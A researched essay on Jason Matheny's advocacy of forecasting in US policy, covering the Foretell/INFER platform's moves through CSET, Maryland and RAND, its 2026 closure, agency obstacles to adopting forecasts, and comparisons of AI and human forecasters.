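In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, two staff members who did well in an internal tournament gave a mixed account of how useful the forecasts were. Joseph Matveyenko, the most accurate, had not yet used the initiative's forecasts directly in his research, but had used similar methods to study past events. He thought that breaking a question into parts improved research even when the probabilities were imperfect. Chris Adams found little value in questions about very unlikely events, such as one on Venezuela and Guyana, and preferred quantities that change every month, such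 as the number of registered drones. His preference suits the scoring method, because crowd forecasts of 1 percent and 3 percent get almost the same Brier score if the event doesn't happen, although the difference could matter a great deal to a planner.

### Whether Matheny is the link

Russell thanked CSET in his letter for its investment in Foretell but did not say who decided on the move. RAND did not say either, in its takeover notice or its review of 2024, and neither document mentions Matheny. The argument that he connects the stages therefore rests mainly on the jobs he held.

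The case that Matheny was involved is much stronger for the move from Maryland to RAND. RAND took over INFER about 19 months after he became its president, and announced that it meant to build the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. Because he had spent years running forecasting tournaments, he very likely knew about this and had a view on it, and he probably approved it. The idea may have been his, or it may have come from RAND's researchers, Cultivate Labs or a funder.

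The move to Maryland is harder to credit to Matheny. He was working on technology and national security at the White House when Open Philanthropy made the grant, so he could have been the kind of client INFER wanted. But he told Statecraft that during his time at the National Security Council he "would have loved access to a tool" that quickly crowdsourced forecasts of an action's consequences. INFER opened about five months before he went to RAND. If it was serving the council in those months, it does not seem to have given him the quick forecasts he wanted.

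Two other connections are weaker than they look. ARLIS has a biography of Matheny on its website, but it lists no role for him at the laboratory, and it dates from after the platform had reached Maryland, since it calls him RAND's president. Matheny also told Statecraft that CSET had operated "under the RAND model" and hired from RAND, but he was talking about the style of its reports, down to the font, and not about forecasting.

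Other people and organizations link the three stages as much as Matheny does. Cultivate Labs ran the software at all three institutions. Open Philanthropy funded the first two stages, and Luke Muehlhauser investigated the Maryland grant for it. Russell, who led the Maryland project, had also managed research programs at IARPA. Because the contractor and funder stayed the same in the move to Maryland, the platform could have got there without Matheny's help.

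Some of the forecasters also went on to work with RAND. Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power behind AI, started on Foretell, where he met with a group every two weeks to work on forecasts, and later became a Pro Forecaster. He worked at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. Jordan Despanie, another professional crowd forecaster, also joined RAND. Molly Hickman ranked among INFER's three best forecasters of all time in January 2024, according to *Team achievements* by Samotsvety, her forecasting team. She later worked with RAND from outside. Their careers show that the platform gave good forecasters a way into policy research, but they aren't evidence of who arranged the transfers.

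### The closure

RAND's press release *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, dated 12 March 2026, still listed the Forecasting Initiative as part of the Global and Emerging Risks division. By 1 August, the platform's website was a read-only archive with a notice reading "The RAND Forecasting Initiative has concluded". The notice gives no date or reason.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's totals since 2020, which include the Georgetown and Maryland years, are 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions, of which it scored 298. That is about 59 forecasts per person, compared with 13 in SciCast and about 100 in ACE. The archive covers seven seasons. The initiative reached its fifth season in 2024, and seasons by then followed the calendar year, so the seventh was probably 2026.

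The archive's front page gives no overall accuracy figure for the crowd, but anyone could now calculate one, because the archive keeps the outcome of every scored question and how the crowd's forecast changed over time. It omits the 183,752 reasons forecasters wrote, enough for more than nine in ten forecasts. These reasons were among the things clients valued most, according to ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to "augment collective intelligence"*.

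RAND has continued to publish on forecasting, though some of this work may have been finished before the closure. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) argues that analysts should add probabilities and carefully designed questions to the techniques they already use, such as scenario planning and red teams, which argue an adversary's side. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews how people forecast the arrival of AI that has the full range of human abilities and where their methods fall short.

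Foretell's closest descendant is a method the initiative developed with Metaculus, a public forecasting platform where Hickman worked. Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND described it with her in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Like CSET, they start from scenarios and look for early signs of each. They then choose questions by how much the answer would matter to a decision, feed the forecasts back into the scenarios, and revise a scenario when a result contradicts one of its assumptions.

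## Matheny's case for forecasting in policy, and why agencies have not adopted it

Matheny has argued for forecasting mostly in interviews, most fully in two he gave in 2023 as president of RAND. He starts from the book *Expert Political Judgment*, in which Tetlock scored forecasts of world events over 20 years and found that many were little better than chance. Governments stake enormous sums on such judgments. Matheny told Statecraft that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were "multi-trillion-dollar decisions", and that making forecasts about a strategy one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions of dollars. Society spends far less than that on improving judgment. He sees this neglect as another reason to work on the problem, because easy gains are more likely where few people have looked for them.

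Some advocates of crowd forecasting use the estimate as a slogan. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo in favor of the method, opens with it.

### What a percentage point is worth

Matheny did not show his working, but he may have taken 1 percent of the cost of a $3 trillion war, which is $30 billion. That would be right if one more point of accuracy made a government one point less likely to start a war it should have avoided. But a forecast saves money only if it changes a decision. Suppose a president will go to war if the estimated chance that a hostile country is about to build a nuclear weapon is above 40 percent. Correcting the estimate from 41 to 39 percent would prevent the war, but correcting it from 56 to 55 percent would not.

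Even then, the president saves much less than $3 trillion on balance, because the weapon might have been real. A small correction changes the decision only when the estimate is close to the threshold, where a mistake costs least. A threshold of 40 percent makes sense for a $3 trillion war only if stopping the weapon is worth $7.5 trillion. At a true chance of 39 percent, the war would have an expected benefit of $2.925 trillion, which is $75 billion less than its cost, so the correction is worth $75 billion.

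If the true chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the estimate is always one point too high, the error leads to the wrong decision one time in a hundred. Each wrong decision costs $37.5 billion on average, so removing the error is worth about $375 million per decision. That is far below Matheny's figure but more than 40 times the grant that paid for INFER.

An estimate that was always 20 percentage points too high would cost $150 billion per decision on average, because a bigger error causes more wrong decisions and makes each of them worse. Matheny's case is therefore stronger for large errors than for the single percentage point he chose. US intelligence agencies made a large error in October 2002, when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

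### What he wants forecasts for

Matheny said that if he had full authority over forecasting in the US government, he would put the National Security Council's key questions on a prediction market or a similar platform. He described the council's staff as short of sleep, food and time to read. A national intelligence estimate, the agencies' coordinated judgment on a question, takes months. Briefers can't easily ask enough analysts to learn whether the council may be about to make a catastrophic mistake. In ChinaTalk's *RAND's Matheny on the Science & Art of Public Policy*, he said that White House staff tended not to use probabilities and made little use of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why.

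He most wanted conditional forecasts, which are easy to misread. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) explains that a forecast of what will happen if a government acts also reflects its reasons for acting. Suppose that sending a fleet lowers the chance of fighting from 40 to 30 percent in a crisis, and from 5 to 3 percent in calm times. Suppose also that crises and calm periods are equally common, and that the fleet sails in 90 percent of crises and 10 percent of calm periods. Fighting then follows 27 percent of the time when the fleet sails and about 9 percent of the time when it stays home. Forecasts of 27 and 9 percent would be accurate, but an official who took them as the effect of sending the fleet would keep it in port, although sending it reduces the risk in both situations.

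The remedy is to ask about crises and calm periods separately. But ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human crowd to forecast.

Matheny's second use for forecasts is warning. If analysts raise their probability of conflict in Kashmir over a month, a colleague can see the change and ask what evidence prompted it. He compared this to a heart rate monitor for the intelligence agencies. This use would depend on analysts recording their reasons as well as their numbers.

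He also wants a leaderboard of people who were accurate when the majority was wrong, so that the platform doesn't become a popularity index. If the leaderboard counted only the majority's mistakes, it would ignore an analyst's own, and she could climb it by contradicting the majority every time. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 20 percent chance and she gives it 60. Her Brier score will be 0.48 better than the crowd's if the event happens and 0.32 worse if it doesn't. The relative Brier score that INFER used counts both outcomes, so it already rewards people for being right when the majority is wrong, without rewarding them just for disagreeing.

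### Questions for new technologies

At IARPA, Matheny also tried to make the agency think ahead about the technologies it paid for. IARPA chose its programs using the Heilmeier questions, a standard list from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. They cover what a program is trying to do, what is new in it, what it will cost and how to tell whether it has worked. They do not cover how an adversary might respond. Under Matheny, IARPA added questions that amount to the following:

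- How long would a major rival need to weaponize the technology after learning of it? How long would a terrorist group need, with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s?
- If someone leaked, stole or copied it, would the United States regret having developed it? What advantage from being first would last?
- How could foreign intelligence services misread the program, and how could IARPA reduce that risk?
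- Can defenses come before the offensive uses, or alongside them?
- Can the design make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- What red team exercises would help to answer these questions, and whose opinion would the program manager respect?

The answer to the question about regret depends on how likely someone is to steal the secret technology. Matheny thinks it prudent to put that chance at 10 percent or more, because guards and locked rooms make officials overconfident. At 10 percent, a technology is not worth developing if its theft would do more than nine times as much harm as its secret use would do good. At 25 percent, the threshold falls to three times.

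Answering the question about rivals requires a forecast, which IARPA could have scored later, at least when a rival did copy the technology. Matheny did not describe any such scoring or name a program that the questions had stopped or changed. The questions may still have made program managers think harder. But without a record of the answers and what followed, IARPA would be relying on the kind of unscored judgment that he criticizes elsewhere.

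His account of the October 2022 US controls on chip exports to China mentions no crowd forecast. He told ChinaTalk that the White House had worked through moves and countermoves, costs and benefits, with a team that knew chips in detail. The White House drew on earlier work by CSET and other think tanks, he said, and agency heads had to agree.

### What became of the tools inside government

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives the fullest account of what the agencies did with IARPA's forecasting tools. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one interviewee estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports over its whole life, or one or two a year.

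The market also had no agency to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the national intelligence estimates, took charge of it and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside the agency's research mission. Funding ran out in 2020. Matheny was IARPA's director for part of that time, so he may have been involved in the decision, but Samotin and colleagues don't say when it was made or who made it.

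ACE had even less lasting effect on the agencies. They circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module among analysts, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to include forecasts from the project's polling method in finished reports.

This is hard to reconcile with what Matheny said as IARPA's director. He told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that IARPA's work on geopolitical forecasting had been "transitioned throughout the IC" (the intelligence community). Asked for an example, he said he had no unclassified one. Both accounts could be true if he meant that analysts across the agencies had used the tools. Thousands of them did, but that is a much weaker test of success than changing what policymakers read. By 2023 he was more downbeat, telling Statecraft that he knew of no such effort still running in the US agencies.

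### Why they went unused

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who knew about the market or ACE, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor. The median interviewee had spent 12 years in government. The researchers began with five possible explanations and sorted the answers under them, often placing one answer under two.

| Obstacle | Interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
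| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was in charge |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers saw no use for numerical probabilities |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Analysts and officials did not know how accurate the forecasts were |
| Ease of use | 8% | Analysts had no time to learn a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they could not follow |

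The order of the top three obstacles means little, because only one more person mentioned the first than the second. The researchers drew these explanations mainly from answers to a question about how to make future programs last, and a good remedy may not reveal the original cause. They found most interviewees through their own contacts in forecasting. The gap between the top three and the other two is large enough to hold despite these problems.

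Matheny says agencies have not adopted forecasting because managers dislike being graded. He cites Robin Hanson's suspicion that leaders care more about protecting their status than about accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers told him, more mildly, that managers look for decisions they can defend to whoever controls their careers.

Several interviewees agreed. One called crowdsourcing "disruptive" because it gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's. Another thought mid-level officials would fear a record of their mistakes. But fear of being graded is only part of what the researchers counted as bureaucratic politics, and it doesn't explain why one analyst had assumed the market's users were "people who were bored," or why officials who had nothing to lose from the scores still found the forecasts irrelevant.

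Many interviewees thought a senior "champion" would solve much of the problem. One suggested putting crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief so that other offices would want their own forecasts included. Matheny likewise says that such programs fade without "top cover" and a protected budget. Yet by his own account, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper and two senior colleagues supported and protected the research. Their backing funded experiments but produced no lasting customer. A champion who wants to read the forecasts would probably help more than one who is willing to fund them.

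Britain's government launched the forecasting site Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020, and Matheny says IARPA's work prompted it. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. About 200 took part each month. Forecasters could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. By February 2023 the site had 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023).

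British officials were willing to have their forecasts scored, at least as volunteers. Unlike the American market, Cosmic Bazaar also had an office responsible for it, under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Its reliance on public information would have suited many of the Americans too. Of the 18 interviewees who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion, nine wanted any future platform to be unclassified, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one. But the American market also had plenty of participants, and we cannot tell from participation whether British ministers acted on the forecasts.

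Sixty percent of the American interviewees favored requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality. Even so, a requirement would at least have put the forecasts in front of readers, which ten years of voluntary use had failed to do.

### Two objections

One interviewee complained that advocates of forecasting spent their effort on "asking things that can be measured" and made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful." Another said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent.

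The second complaint is too sweeping. Raising a forecast from 20 to 40 percent changes the decision if officials act at 30 percent, but not if they act at 60. Officials seldom state their thresholds, so forecasters can't tell which questions need precise answers. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which finer probabilities influenced national security professionals' decisions.

The complaint about measurable questions is harder to answer. Interviewees suggested taking questions from the National Security Strategy or the council's own requests, which would make them more relevant. Breaking large issues into small questions, as CSET and INFER did, also helps, but neither program scored the conclusions it drew from the answers.

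Matheny replies that a tournament also shows what nobody can forecast. An agency can then stop relying on predictions in those areas. He told The Cipher Brief that IARPA had funded attempts to predict financial events in Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and that the researchers could not beat the markets. He saw more promise in forecasting disease outbreaks, where no company was making billions from forecasts.

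The other objection comes from RAND, whose researchers work on decision-making under deep uncertainty, meaning methods for cases where nobody can give a trustworthy probability. They look for policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures. In *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), Matheny called this "the other side" of his earlier work on precise forecasts and said that many important problems were of this kind. His example was AI, where researchers disagreed about when various capabilities would arrive. Safety testing, better laboratory security and caution about releasing models openly could all help on several timescales.

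Made-up losses for three policies toward a dangerous technology show how the two approaches fit together:

| Policy | Loss if it arrives early | Loss if it arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Test systems and secure laboratories | 30 | 10 |
| Crash program | 10 | 60 |

Testing and security have the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of early arrival is between about 13 and 71 percent, so experts who put it at 20 and at 60 percent can adopt the same policy. A forecast would matter only if it could show that the chance was outside that range, which is much easier than finding the exact number. Forecasts can't help when the losses themselves are guesses, or when the table doesn't include the future that actually occurs. Those conditions are usual for choices that play out over decades, so RAND's objection holds for them.

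In his own case for acting on AI risk, Matheny pointed to a 2023 statement in which leading researchers called AI an extinction risk, not to scored forecasts. Schneider objected that a follower of Tetlock should not simply defer to experts. Matheny answered that Tetlock's work shows expertise matters but does not always come with the usual credentials. That is a fair reading of the research, but the signatories gave no probability or date, so nobody can score their statement.

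### People and machines

As director of IARPA, Matheny expected the best forecasts to come from people and machines together. He said at an event reported by The Cipher Brief that the winning teams in the agency's hybrid competitions combined the two. Machines could collect far more information than people. IARPA's Open Source Indicators program, for instance, detected Ebola in West Africa from local news of a suspicious fever and from satellite images of crowded clinics. People supplied judgment about human behavior, for which he thought no algorithm existed.

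AI systems have since become good at the judgment as well. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose results on ForecastBench, a standard test, were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably become as good as skilled human forecasters. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models still couldn't compete with the best people.

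The newest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), came out on 1 December 2026. It set ten professional forecasters from Metaculus against a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question, effectively a tie. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

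All 274 bots together did much worse than the best ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points, perhaps because many of them made the same mistakes.

These contests compare people with bots, so they don't test Matheny's claim that the two do best together. He could be right even if people and bots are about equally accurate, provided they get different questions wrong. If they read the same news and reason alike, adding people will raise costs but do little to improve accuracy.

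AI systems already have an advantage in giving the quick answers Matheny wanted at the National Security Council. Alexander says a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, while an AI system can take a new question at once. An AI system could also work through the hundreds of combinations that a careful conditional forecast needs, though it is less certain that it would do this well. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

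Both human and AI forecasters have done poorly at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, but AI solved one within months.
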